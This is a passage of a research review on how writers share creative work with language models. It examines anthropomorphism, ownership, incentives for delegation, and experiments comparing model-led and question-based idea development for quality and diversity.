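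The researchers may have encouraged this way of talking too. They write that they thought of the model as an intelligent collaborator throughout, and in the first session they asked participants how they would collaborate with it. They didn't measure mind perception with a questionnaire, so we can't compare P3 with someone who never heard the word "collaborate."

Other comments sound more like belief in a mind. P4 felt understood when she got her firefly app, and P2 said the AI seemed to know what he was about to say. But P2 also complained that a human can cope with ambiguity while the model needs very specific instructions. He once asked for five film titles that used metaphors and got nine that didn't. Within one study, he described the model as almost a mind reader, as perfectly obedient and as too literal. He was probably reacting to whichever output he was thinking of, and may not have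 had a settled view of what the model was.

Another problem is that P3's sense of control doesn't match where his plot came from. His story began with John, a man who opened his eyes and managed to sit up. GPT-3 added a woman on a monitor who welcomed John back. P3 then had John ask who she was and where he was. GPT-3 wrote that she had to keep her identity secret and that John had woken in a space station after fifty years of cryogenic sleep. P3 was impressed by a plot he hadn't thought of, and said he would follow these ideas directly.

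When P3 had John ask where he was, he in effect asked the model what the story was about. He could still have deleted the space station, but the model had come up with the situation that the rest of the story would have to explain. Whether P3 or the model led depends on whether leading means having the last word or supplying the core idea.

Wan and colleagues treat this exchange as a return from implementation to ideation, which fits their table. The exchange fits less well with the claim that the model led only when writers had run out of ideas. P3 said he would use the model when that happened, but also to explore other possibilities, and a writer who is exploring can take up someone else's plot without being stuck.

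### The same remark in a second paper

The "second mind" comparison appears again in *Polymind* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a diagramming program for prewriting. To inform its design, the researchers first had ten people develop a science fiction or thriller plot with GPT-3, pen and paper. They report that participants "already anthropomorphized the LLM as a collaborator" and gave it distinct tasks, some divergent and some convergent. Participants preferred to keep the initiative unless they ran out of ideas.

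Anthropomorphism and delegation appear together here as well, but the details are too similar to those of the first group for this to be a second group of writers.

| | Study published in 2024 | First study in *Polymind* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 students in creative subjects, all ethnically Chinese, with English as a second language | 10 people who fit the same description |
| Program | GPT-3 Playground | GPT-3 Playground |
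| P3 | Compares the model to a second mind that works in parallel and gives ideas on request | Makes the same comparison in nearly the same words |
| P4 | Dislikes the superhero ending of her science fiction script | Tells the model to avoid superhero endings in her science fiction story |
| Who wanted examples or templates for prompts | P2, P7 and P10, among others | P2, P7 and P10, among others |

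The two papers also have the same first and last authors. The simplest explanation is that they draw at least partly on the same sessions, although Wan, Li and colleagues present theirs as a separate study and describe the recruitment differently. Without a clear account of how the two groups of participants relate, the papers should count as one piece of evidence.

Even a completely separate study of this kind would provide little evidence about whether anthropomorphism leads to delegation. Wan, Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of a mind people saw in the model. Their main signs of anthropomorphism are P3's comparison and P4's correction of the model's ending, which she worded as if she were giving feedback to a person. But people also normally operate a language model by giving it feedback in ordinary sentences.

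### Experienced writers who call it a tool

More recent interviews with experienced writers give a very different picture. *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes a program in which people work on a story's "beats", short descriptions of dramatic actions, before any prose exists. The writer creates the characters and the opening situation of a scene, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, simulates what the characters do next. The writer can accept a beat, try again, steer the characters towards a particular outcome or write the beat by hand. At the end, the program turns the beats into prose.

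Five people used it for three days on stories of their own choosing. All had substantial creative experience and had used AI writing tools before, and all described the AI as a tool. One said that a collaborator would have to come up with its own ideas as an equal, and that the AI couldn't act without input while a writer could write without the AI. Another said, "Nobody says the hammer made the fence." A third pointed out how much work it takes to get anything usable. Even a participant who wanted the program to generate lots of material to choose from felt that their own input was directing the process.

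The first of these reasons is close to what P3 observed. P3 liked that the model gave him ideas when he asked and called it a second mind, while the *TombWriter* participant noticed that the AI did nothing until somebody asked and called it a tool. They gave the same behaviour opposite labels, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much of the story came from the model.

The hammer comparison has a similar weakness, because a writer can sincerely call something a tool and still take ideas from it, which isn't possible with a hammer. One of the five called the program a "creative discovery tool" because it offered perspectives that writers wouldn't reach without outside help, and said it had picked up a religious element that the writer had completely forgotten.

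The participants may also have picked up their vocabulary from the researchers. Andersson and Elmqvist call their approach "story archeology", after Stephen King's idea that stories are like fossils that a writer digs up, and they describe the plan of characters, scenes and beats as an instrument. Participants had a half-hour introduction that covered this concept before they started, and they all talked about tools. In the Hong Kong study, a participant said he liked to collaborate after the researchers had used that word themselves. The groups also differed in experience, model and interface, so it's hard to say what produced the different labels.

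All five writers said the story was theirs, for different reasons. One concluded that it wouldn't exist without them. Another felt ownership of whatever creativity they had put in directly. Several still felt that their voice had disappeared, because the characters didn't speak or act as they had imagined. One had been "really in control up until the last step", when the model turned the beats into prose, and was then reluctant to claim text that was so obviously AI-generated. These writers had directed the plot closely, but still lost some of their voice or sense of ownership because the model led the writing of the sentences.

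### Where a writer adds the egg

Writers disagree about which part of the work makes it theirs. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) takes its title from a novelist's story about 1950s pancake mix. He said the mix needed only water, which made people feel they were cheating, so the manufacturers told them to add an egg. The recipe didn't need the egg, but adding it made the pancakes feel homemade.

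Carrera and colleagues gave nine professional creative writers and nine other people one of three writing programs. When asked, each program used GPT-3.5 to add a paragraph to the end of the text. They differed in how they presented this:

- Wordsworth had a chat window with a robot icon, and its text appeared one character at a time.
- Autowrite had menus for tone and style, and sliders for creativity and verbosity.
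- Magic Quill had a single button surrounded by sparkles.

In one study, people used an AI writing program for 15 minutes and then talked about control and ownership. Those who didn't write professionally tended to feel that a text was theirs if the ideas were theirs. Professionals cared more about the words, and one suggested counting how many of the AI's words she had kept unchanged. Others judged ownership by effort, including a poet who said he would have to have "sweated it out" before he could claim a piece.

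It can be hard to say who leads, because writers care about different parts of the work. A hobbyist who supplies a premise may feel that she led the whole project even if the model wrote every sentence. A novelist may take a plot from the model and still feel that he led, because he cares most about the sentences.

Autowrite's menus and sliders gave some users a sense of control even though they had no effect on the text. Carrera and colleagues left them unconnected because they needed the programs to work identically. One participant still felt more confident because she believed she could improve the text by adjusting the settings. Another turned down the verbosity and creativity and noticed that little changed. All the participants did have control over the text, but only because they could edit or delete what the AI wrote.

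Carrera and colleagues also conclude that the chat version made people think more about who had contributed the ideas. If so, presenting an AI as a partner could make writers more alert to how much it is leading, which would work against the chain from human-like features to over-reliance. The evidence is thin, though. Of the four people they quote in support, three weren't professional writers, a group that tended to care about ideas anyway, and the participant list shows that one of those three had used Autowrite instead. A novelist who did use the chat version was worried about words rather than ideas, and stopped thinking of herself as the author because the AI was putting its own language into the text.

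A comedy writer who used the chat version didn't treat it as an equal because, he said, an AI can't defend its choices. When he challenges his human collaborator, the collaborator can explain why a line works and sometimes persuades him. Since an AI can't do that, he would rather it mirrored his own choices. Several of the students in Hong Kong had also wanted GPT-3 to defend its ideas, but Wordsworth couldn't because its replies in the chat window came from a script. A current chatbot will fluently defend almost any plot twist on request, so his objection no longer applies, but the defence doesn't make the twist any better.

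### Did writers keep the big picture by choice?

Once they had a concrete idea, most of the students in Hong Kong decided the storyline themselves and used GPT-3 to fill in details. They may have preferred to work this way. P3 said as much, and many people would find it dull to write up somebody else's plot.

Writers could also keep the lead because of GPT-3's weaknesses. P6 first offered it the lead, trying many times to get it to develop his main storyline, in which some travellers catch the last bus to a village. GPT-3 wrote that the bus was out of service, although the travellers were already on it. He concluded that the model couldn't understand what he was writing and decided to use it only for details or ideas. P3 also gave the model's poor comprehension as a reason to look after the big picture himself, so one person could have both motives.

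If writers keep control of the plot because models handle it badly, they should hand over more of it as models improve, but better models shouldn't change much if the reason is that writers enjoy plotting or regard the plot as theirs.

*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, developed a writing app with the help of 42 experts from theatre, television and film. The app ran on Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3, and used elaborate prompts to plan a story before writing it. The experts thought it was better at structure than at dialogue or style, so the weakness that put P6 off had become a relative strength. Yet one writer wanted it "to help me write as opposed to writing it in my place". Seven reported that small changes could lead the app to replan the whole story, which Mirowski and colleagues describe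 as a loss of agency. One of the seven couldn't add a character without upsetting the rest of the plot.

This favours preference as the explanation, as does a remark from the later evaluation of *Polymind*, where a participant said she could have generated a complete outline but wanted to build the story from her own fragments. Still, these writers did use the model for some of the plot work. Many of the experts in the *Fabula* study valued it for getting started, and one would use it only for ideas at the very beginning. The students let GPT-3 lead at this same stage.

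For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers from different fields and found that creative writers were fairly open to help with planning but protective of their sentences. One novelist said that his ideas often seem to be circulating already, while his sentences set him apart. Academic writers tended to do the reverse and protect their ideas. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that writers generally accept AI support early on and resist it later, when control over style matters most. *Holding the Line* (2024) adds that openness to AI seems to vary with a writer's attitude to the particular project.

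The students may have divided the work differently because they never had to produce a finished draft, so they had few sentences of their own to protect. They also seem to have written in English, their second language, and would have found it hard to match GPT-3's fluent descriptions. The researchers had assigned the genre, and the students might never look at the story again.

Better models could therefore affect different writers in different ways. People keep some of the work for themselves for reasons unrelated to quality. One professional writer told Reza and colleagues that she would feel "a little violated" if an AI learned to imitate her style, so a more capable model would make things worse for her. Another participant didn't trust the AI's writing enough, and might relax if it improved. Models will most likely take over more of whatever a writer doesn't regard as her own contribution,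 which could well be the plot for the novelist with ideas in the air.

None of these studies gave the same writers the same task with both a weak and a strong model, and most of the evidence is what people said they wanted. Experienced writers have a professional identity to protect and may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that the model came up with the story. P3, who had no such reputation at stake, said he would provide the structure and general storyline himself, but then accepted the model's space station, mysterious woman and fifty years of sleep.

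## What makes people hand over more or less of the work

To find out why people hand over more or less of a creative task, researchers have to let them decide how much to hand over, and many studies don't let them. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) covered 61 studies of developing ideas with language models. The models mostly generated or refined ideas, and less often defined the problem or chose between ideas. But many of these studies describe systems that researchers built to help with particular stages, and in some of them the model did a whole stage alone. The pattern is therefore better evidence of what designers wanted from a model than of what users would have asked it to do.

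Many experiments let people use a model only for brainstorming or only for completing text. Two recent experiments with money at stake gave people more freedom, and their results seem to conflict.

### What the reward is for

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether people use AI differently when originality pays. In one experiment, 200 people each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In another, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In both experiments, half the participants had an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the other half wrote alone.

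The researchers told half of the story writers that they were in a competition with thousands of entries, and that only the most original stories, at most the top quarter, would earn a bonus. The other half had to imagine that they were handing in the first assignment of a writing class, and any story that met a set standard of organisation, grammar and spelling would earn a bonus. The researchers offered the pitch writers similar rewards.

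Jo and Raghavan then estimated how much of each finished text came from the AI. They divided the stories into overlapping runs of ten words and the pitches into overlapping runs of three. They counted a run as AI text if it appeared in one of the AI's replies but not in the writer's request. For the pitches, the median share of AI text was 87% when writers were rewarded for technical quality and 67% when they were rewarded for originality. The AI's share of the stories shifted in the same direction.

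Writers with an originality bonus kept less of what the AI wrote than those with a quality bonus, but they still used it. In the story experiment, they spent up to 50% more time writing prompts. Most people in both bonus groups asked for at least one complete draft (91% of the story writers with AI and 83% of the pitch writers).

These results need replicating, because Jo and Raghavan hadn't planned the analysis of AI text in advance. Besides offering the two groups different bonuses, they also told the originality group to find their voice and be as creative as possible, and those instructions alone might have had the same effect.

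In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) found that incentives had little effect. They asked 360 people in Venice, mostly students on economics-related courses, what they would create if they could do it with their thoughts alone. Participants answered in about 150 words, and 212 of the 360 had access to ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Four outside judges rated the creativity of each text from 1 to 10.

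The researchers compared three ways of paying participants. With a piece rate, people earned €0.60 for each point of their average score. In a tournament, the best of four earned €2.40 per point and the others got nothing. In a lottery, one person in four won €15 whatever they had written.

| Payment | Used the AI at all | Average number of queries | Asked the AI for an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 79% | 3.3 | 48% |
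| Piece rate | 68% | 3.1 | 44% |
| Tournament | 82% | 2.6 | 39% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But each group was fairly small, and the results are compatible with anything from 26 percentage points fewer requests for ideas to 6 points more in the tournament than in the lottery. Atzori and colleagues therefore can't rule out a moderate effect of competition on who supplies the idea, though they can rule out a huge one.

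A likely reason the two papers disagree is that Atzori and colleagues changed how strongly pay depended on the score, whereas Jo and Raghavan changed what kind of text earned the money. Everyone in the Venice tournament was writing for judges of creativity, and using the AI was associated with higher scores, so someone who badly wanted to win had no obvious reason to use less of it. An originality bonus gives people a reason to cut AI text if they suspect that everyone else's assistant is writing something similar. The size of the payments doesn't explain the disagreement. A winning text with an average score would have earned about €15 in Venice, while a top grade for technical quality in the pitch experiment was worth $2.

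The lottery group also seems to have tried about as hard as the others, although nothing they wrote could change their pay. Their texts were about as long and scored about as well. Money could therefore have done little to increase their effort.

The studies also measured overlap differently. Atzori and colleagues compared the vocabulary of each finished text with the vocabulary of everything the AI had written, while Jo and Raghavan counted runs of words that matched exactly. Someone who paraphrased an AI draft could still score high on shared vocabulary, but their count of exact matches would fall sharply. If rewards mainly affect whether people paste or rewrite, the vocabulary measure could easily miss the effect.

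Neither experiment shows whether an originality bonus would make a writer work out the plot herself rather than leave it to the AI. Jo and Raghavan's story writers had up to five minutes to outline a character, a conflict and an ending before getting access to the AI, and they had to send it at least one prompt.

### What happens after someone asks for an idea

Atzori and colleagues recorded every chat, so they could see who asked for ideas and what followed. About three quarters of the people with access used the AI, and 91 of the 212 asked it for an idea at least once. Access raised the average creativity score by about 0.4 points, but people who had access but never used it did no better than people without it.

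The number of queries also mattered. In the statistical model, sending q queries changed the expected score by 0.269q − 0.017q², which peaks at about eight queries. Most people sent far fewer, so the falling part of the curve probably rests on a small number of heavy users. People also chose how many queries to send, and someone may send a twelfth because the first eleven went badly. Atzori and colleagues point to an experiment by Huang that limited how many queries people could make and found a similar curve, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

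The number of queries is a poor measure of how much work someone hands over. A writer who asks eight times for help improving a phrase still does more of the work than one who asks once for the whole text.

Asking the AI for an idea is closer to giving up the lead. People who asked for one ended up with texts that overlapped more with the AI's replies, by about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Texts with more overlap tended to score higher, by about 0.85 points across the full scale. Overlap therefore accounts for about 0.26 points (0.30 × 0.85) of the 0.44-point difference in scores associated with asking for an idea. Atzori and colleagues couldn't distinguish the remaining difference, about 0.19 points, from zero. They conclude that the AI helped people mainly by developing and expressing ideas, rather than by supplying better ones.

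That conclusion is too strong. The estimate of 0.19 is so uncertain that the true figure could be larger than 0.26. Measuring overlap also doesn't separate an idea from its wording. Suppose ChatGPT suggests a machine that turns memories into perfume, and the writer uses the idea but writes every sentence herself. "Memories" and "perfume" will still appear in both texts, so the overlap measure will count some of the idea's value as AI-assisted writing.

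The link between asking for an idea and using more of the AI's language is much clearer. One handover may lead to another. Once the AI has proposed the perfume machine, it's convenient to ask how the machine works and keep the answer. But some students may have wanted to do less of the work from the start. Researchers could test these explanations by giving randomly chosen writers an AI's idea and measuring how much of the writing they delegate.

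### People who already use AI hand over more

In both sets of experiments, people with more experience of AI relied on it more. The Venice participants reported how often they had used AI in the past year on a six-step scale, and each step up was associated with a 4.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of using ChatGPT during the task. Jo and Raghavan compared participants who kept more AI text than the median with those who kept less. In the story experiment, those who kept more rated their familiarity with AI for writing at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for those who kept less. The gap was similar for the pitches.

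Jo and Raghavan found no sign that experienced users wrote more sophisticated prompts or had better methods for being original, even though experience should have shown them how generic AI text can be. They may delegate more because they have learned to trust the AI or got into the habit of using it. Or they may have become experienced because they already liked to delegate writing.

Familiarity could also weaken the link between seeing a chatbot as a partner and relying on it. If technology seems less human once people are used to it, a writer could rely on a chatbot more over time while seeing it less as a partner.

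Atzori and colleagues found the opposite association for books. Each step up in the number of books people had at home, for example from 11–50 to 51–100, went with a 6.9-point fall in the chance of using the AI. They suggest that people with more "cultural capital" may feel more confident about finding their own ideas. However, they didn't measure confidence, and people who own a lot of books may also enjoy writing more.

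Jo and Raghavan's participants gave two main reasons for keeping little AI text. Some had tried the assistant and thought its writing was poor or sounded computer-generated. Others objected on principle, including a novelist who said they severely objected to AI in creative writing.

### What people say they would delegate

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they imagined an AI that could do it completely and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

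| Area | Average amount people would delegate |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Creative work ranked second from the bottom of the nine areas, but it was almost level with ordinary work and medicine. People wanted the AI to do nothing at all in 18.3% of the creative cases, compared with 16.0% across all nine areas. So most people were willing to delegate some creative work, and as a group they weren't much more protective of it than of their jobs.

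The average could hide large differences between creative tasks. Each person saw only one of the five tasks, chosen at random, which leaves fewer than 60 answers for a typical task. People also answered about the whole task, so a writer who wants an AI to do "a moderate amount" might mean proposing the plot or correcting punctuation.

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for that task before, or if they wanted the AI to take a leading role. Those who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less, by 0.08 points for each point of worry.

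The result for trust fits the idea that human-like features lead people to trust an AI and then rely on it too much. But people rated their trust and their willingness to hand over work in the same survey, and the AI was imaginary. Someone who hates a chore may rate the AI as trustworthy partly because she wants to hand the chore over. The estimates are also averages across all nine areas, and fulfilment could matter much more for writing a short story than for booking a hotel.

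Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted any AI involvement to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the answers they could classify, two thirds asked for help or suggestions, almost half asked the AI to carry out the task or an action itself, and some asked for both. The researchers emphasise that many people want to keep the final decision, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control. Others may have thought their control too obvious to mention. The question was also about what the AI should do, so people had less reason to describe their own part.

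### When players turned suggestions down

Someone who says she would delegate half of a creative task to an AI might still refuse the next word it suggests. *Nonslop* recorded decisions about single words in a game whose story involves a superior AI trying to learn from what remains of human individuality. Players write short answers to prompts while a small language model suggests the next word. The game penalises them for using the suggestion, and the harder version doesn't let them use it at all.

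The 74 players wrote 214 valid answers and made no attempt to use a suggested word in 73.8% of them. Players averaged 0.12 attempts per answer on creative prompts, such as inventing a holiday, and 0.79 on prompts that asked for an explanation.

This sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only 17 answers to creative prompts, so the average of 0.12 comes from two attempts. Eight players made more than half of all the attempts in the game, and the averages could have changed considerably if a few of them chose more explanatory prompts. The game also seems to have counted any use of a suggested word, even if the player hadn't meant to accept the suggestion. An explanation of how rain forms is easier to predict than the customs of an imaginary holiday, so players writing explanations would use the model's words by accident more often.

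People don't always turn down AI text in creative work. In Jo and Raghavan's study, nine in ten of the people who wrote stories with AI asked it for a complete draft. They had to use the assistant at least once, whereas *Nonslop* players broke the rules if they accepted a word. A single word also saves little effort, and a player who already has a holiday in mind may find it quicker to type her own next word than to consider a suggested one.

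### Users who ask for the same story again and again

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied what people do with a chatbot when no researcher has set them a task. They analysed 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access without an account in return for agreeing that their chats could become public.

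About 34% of the conversations with the chatbot included a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play, fan fiction and "what if" questions about existing characters. Just 2% of the people who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When only one conversation is counted per user, the share of fiction falls to 7.1%.

Gupta and colleagues call some of these people "infinite story demanders" because they request the same story, or one very like it, over long periods. The most active user started one scene of fan fiction based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months. The prompt was often a long dialogue that broke off mid-line, and the model finished the line and took the scene to a slightly different ending each time. For the ten most active users, 85% of opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats, compared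 with 42% for the average user with at least two fiction conversations.

It's hard to say whether these people are collaborators or readers. Another user wrote a 182-word prompt about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. The prompt named her mother's school, revealed the killer in a murder mystery, and had Meredith buy a scarf at a market, but it left all the dialogue to the model. GPT-3.5 turned this into a 679-word story that used almost every detail. The user asked for dozens of versions over a couple of weeks, making the scarf magical in some and giving Meredith a new motive in others.

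The story is human-led because the core idea came from the user, although the model wrote nearly all of the sentences. The user was also the story's audience, and possibly its only one. Gupta and colleagues propose the term "solipsistic reader-writer" for someone who directs a story and then reads it without involving another person. They say they don't know whether these users shared their stories or why they kept asking for more. Some might have been preparing a role-playing game for friends.

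People may repeat a prompt because they enjoy seeing the same scene turn out differently, as Gupta and colleagues suspect, or because no version is quite right. The most active user provides some evidence for both. After many attempts with the same prompt, this user would usually add part of one of the model's replies to it, which suggests they had finally got a version worth building on. Some of the model's inventions therefore became part of the premise, so the lead could have gradually shifted to the model without the user ever asking for an idea.

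Another case is much closer to pure reading. In April 2025, a fan-fiction author complained on Reddit that a devoted reader had been putting each new chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one, because the reader didn't want to wait two weeks for the author to publish it. This reader supplied neither the premise nor the sentences, and probably wouldn't have called the result a collaboration.

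The writer Ted Chiang has argued that a prompt contains very few choices, while art depends on a huge number of small ones. Gupta and colleagues reply that readers of some genres may care mostly about the large choices, such as which characters fall in love. These readers can make the large choices in the prompt and let the model vary the rest. The novelist interviewed by Reza and colleagues did roughly the opposite, guarding his sentences more than his ideas.

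WildChat users aren't typical of everyone who writes with AI. The free service may have attracted people who wanted to get around the limits on ordinary accounts, and the researchers' classifier labelled 27% of the fiction conversations as sexually explicit. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and their replies averaged 385 words. Someone who wanted a long story had to keep asking for more, but might now get it in one reply.

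### Feeling in control and being in control

Chat logs can show what people handed over, but not whether they were aware of it. Jo and Raghavan asked the participants with AI to describe their strategy after writing. Most described the AI as a tool that gave them a draft or a structure, which they then refined by editing the text to their taste and making it sound more like them. People who had kept a lot of AI text said this too. Jo and Raghavan conclude that participants generally felt in control however they had used the assistant.

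This looks like a gap between sense of control and user agency, especially for the pitches. In the group with a bonus for technical quality, half of the people submitted a pitch in which at least 87% of the three-word runs came from the AI. But three words is a short run, and everyone had the same fact sheet on the camera's features. A writer's phrase about the zoom, for example, counted as AI text if the AI had used it first. The shares were lower when the researchers used ten-word runs instead.

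Jo and Raghavan inferred how participants felt about control from the way they described their strategies, without asking them directly. Before the task, the researchers had also emphasised that participants were responsible for whatever they submitted, which may have encouraged them to describe themselves as in charge.

To judge who was in control, it is better to compare what people planned with what they submitted than to count the AI text, because even an accurate count can't show who supplied the plot. Jo and Raghavan collected the story writers' outlines, their chats with the assistant and a copy of the text every five seconds. Researchers could use these to check whether the conflict and ending in each finished story came from the writer or the assistant, and whether writers who didn't keep their own plot felt any less in control.

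## What happens to ideas when the model leads

The debt in Ines's story came from the chatbot, and it may be the best thing in the story. It may also appear in a dozen other entries to the same competition, if other writers got stuck and asked the same chatbot for help. Researchers therefore look at both the quality of each idea and the diversity of the whole set. In experiments, letting a model lead has tended to raise quality and reduce diversity.

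The best evidence comes from Maier and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different ways of working with the same model.

### Five ways to develop an idea

The 486 participants, all from the UK, had to find a creative new use for parts of a car, such as the cameras, lights or speakers. This was a version of the alternative uses test, a standard exercise in divergent thinking in which people usually think of other uses for a brick or a fork. Each participant worked in one of five ways, and those with AI all used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

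- In the control group, people wrote and revised an idea without AI.
- In the ordinary chat group, people could ask GPT-4.1 whatever they liked and copy its answers.
- In the model-led group, people wrote an idea in at most 10 words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote it in up to 40 words, following an instruction to make it more novel, useful and detailed.
- In the suggestion group, people wrote an idea and GPT-4.1 offered three more surprising ideas along the same lines. Later it offered three ways to make the idea more useful. People wrote the revised versions themselves.
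- In the question group, GPT-4.1 gave people a fact about the car part they had chosen and asked how it could inspire a new version of their idea. It then did the same with an analogy from another field. People wrote an alternative each time, chose their favourite version and answered further questions, for example about who would use it.

Maier and colleagues call the suggestion and question modes human-led. People in every group could edit their idea before submitting it. Four people with experience in a car manufacturer's innovation department then rated each idea for originality and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings to measure its quality.

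| Way of working | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental work (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. They call this number d, and usually treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

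Ideas were better than those people produced alone when the model led (d = 0.55) and, to a lesser extent, when it asked questions (d = 0.36). Ordinary chat made almost no difference (d = 0.02). The model-led ideas still averaged only 3.11, and the raters' instructions defined 3 as "low".

The result for ordinary chat is surprising, because most people use language models this way and GPT-4.1 was clearly able to improve the ideas. Maier and colleagues think people need some experience with prompts to get good results. The model-led group needed none because the researchers had already written a good instruction for them, so the researchers deserve some of the credit for the "model-led" ideas.

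The questions also led to more diverse ideas than the model-led mode did (d = 0.76), and people felt more ownership of them (d = 0.57). The questions took more mental work (d = 0.86), but mainly because the model-led mode made the task easier. The control group found the task almost as demanding as the question group did.

The control group, which had no AI, came up with ideas about halfway between those of the model-led and question groups in diversity. The gap between those two groups therefore seems to come partly from the rewrites making ideas more alike and partly from the questions making them more varied. People who got questions felt more ownership than people who got rewrites, but the control group felt the most.

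### Why it isn't enough to leave the person in charge

People in the suggestion group decided what went into their idea, wrote it themselves, and did almost as much mental work as the question group. But their ideas were not significantly better than those of people working alone (d = 0.13), and they had no significant advantage over the model-led group in diversity or ownership.

Two raters checked what people had added in 20 randomly chosen conversations from each group that used AI. In the model-led group, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without elaborating on it. In the suggestion group, 25% added nothing of their own and another 55% added only details that GPT-4.1 had already suggested. In the question group, everyone in the sample contributed something substantial, and 40% added a new idea that built on the original. One person first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After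 GPT-4.1 pointed out that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

Twenty conversations per group is a small sample, but the pattern is strong. The model-led group wasn't necessarily careless. The experts preferred the rewrites to what people wrote alone, so accepting one was a sensible way to get a good result with little effort. The counts can't show whether people still judged the quality of a rewrite before accepting it.

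The suggestion mode is also a doubtful example of human-led work, because GPT-4.1 had already developed the idea in three directions before the person wrote anything more. Each suggestion was 40 to 60 words long and complete enough to submit.

The questions may have worked because they made people come up with two more ideas before settling on one, which nobody asked the control group to do. People who have to think of three ideas and pick the best may do better than people who think of one, with or without AI. Testing this would have required a group that got the same kinds of questions from a printed card.

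### How to measure the diversity of ideas

Maier and colleagues measured diversity by turning each idea into a vector, which is a list of numbers. They used an OpenAI program that gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An idea's diversity score is one minus the cosine between its vector and the mean of all the other vectors in its group:

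diversity = 1 − cos(idea, mean of the others)

The real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose that three people have ideas with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The score for (1, 0) takes four steps:

1. Average the other two vectors, which gives (0.3, 0.9).
2. Multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.3.
3. Divide by the lengths of the two vectors, which are 1 and √(0.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.95. The cosine is about 0.32.
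4. Subtract this from 1 to get a diversity score of about 0.68.

The same steps give about 0.55 for (0, 1) and 0.01 for (0.6, 0.8), so the group's average is about 0.42.

Now suppose everyone has had much the same idea, and the vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), which are nearly parallel. The mean of the last two is (1, 0.15), which points almost the same way as (1, 0), so the score for (1, 0) is only 0.01. The group's average score is below 0.01.

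In the more varied group, the idea (0.6, 0.8) scores almost zero because it lies between the other two, even though nobody else had it. This shows a weakness of the measure, which captures how far an idea is from the centre of the group. An original idea can be close to the centre.

An irrelevant idea, such as a recipe for soup, can also count as diverse because it is unlike the others. Maier and colleagues suspect that something like this helped the ordinary chat group, where some people hadn't kept to the task. That group's ideas were as diverse as the question group's but no better than the control group's.

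Text length also seems to affect the diversity scores. Everyone in the model-led and human-led modes wrote an initial idea before getting any help, and the researchers had assigned them at random, so these ideas should have been about equally diverse. But they scored about 0.50 in the model-led group and 0.37 in the question group, probably because the model-led group had only 10 words. After people worked with GPT-4.1, the score fell by 0.09 in the model-led group and rose by 0.07 in the question group. Some of that fall could come from turning short, rough phrases into tidy paragraphs in a single style. Two of the three model-led ideas that Maier and colleagues print begin with the word "Transform".

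### The 10-word limit and the second experiment

Maier and colleagues imposed the 10-word limit so that GPT-4.1 would do most of the creative work rather than just polish an idea someone had already developed. But the limit applied only to the model-led group, which makes the comparison less fair. People may have felt little ownership simply because they had written so few words. A short idea also leaves more for the model to fill in, which could make the results more alike.

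In a second experiment, with 640 people, the researchers therefore limited the initial idea to 15 words in every group. They also changed the task to inventing a product for British university students that would cost less than £40, and 320 students rated the results.

| Comparison | d in the first experiment | d in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: model's rewrite against no AI | 0.55 | 0.50 |
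| Quality: questions against no AI | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Quality: suggestions against no AI | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Quality: ordinary chat against no AI | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Diversity: questions against model's rewrite | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ownership: questions against model's rewrite | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The results for quality and ownership held up, so the uneven word limit probably didn't cause them. The diversity advantage of questions shrank by about half. The word limit may have exaggerated that advantage originally, but the new task could also explain the drop.

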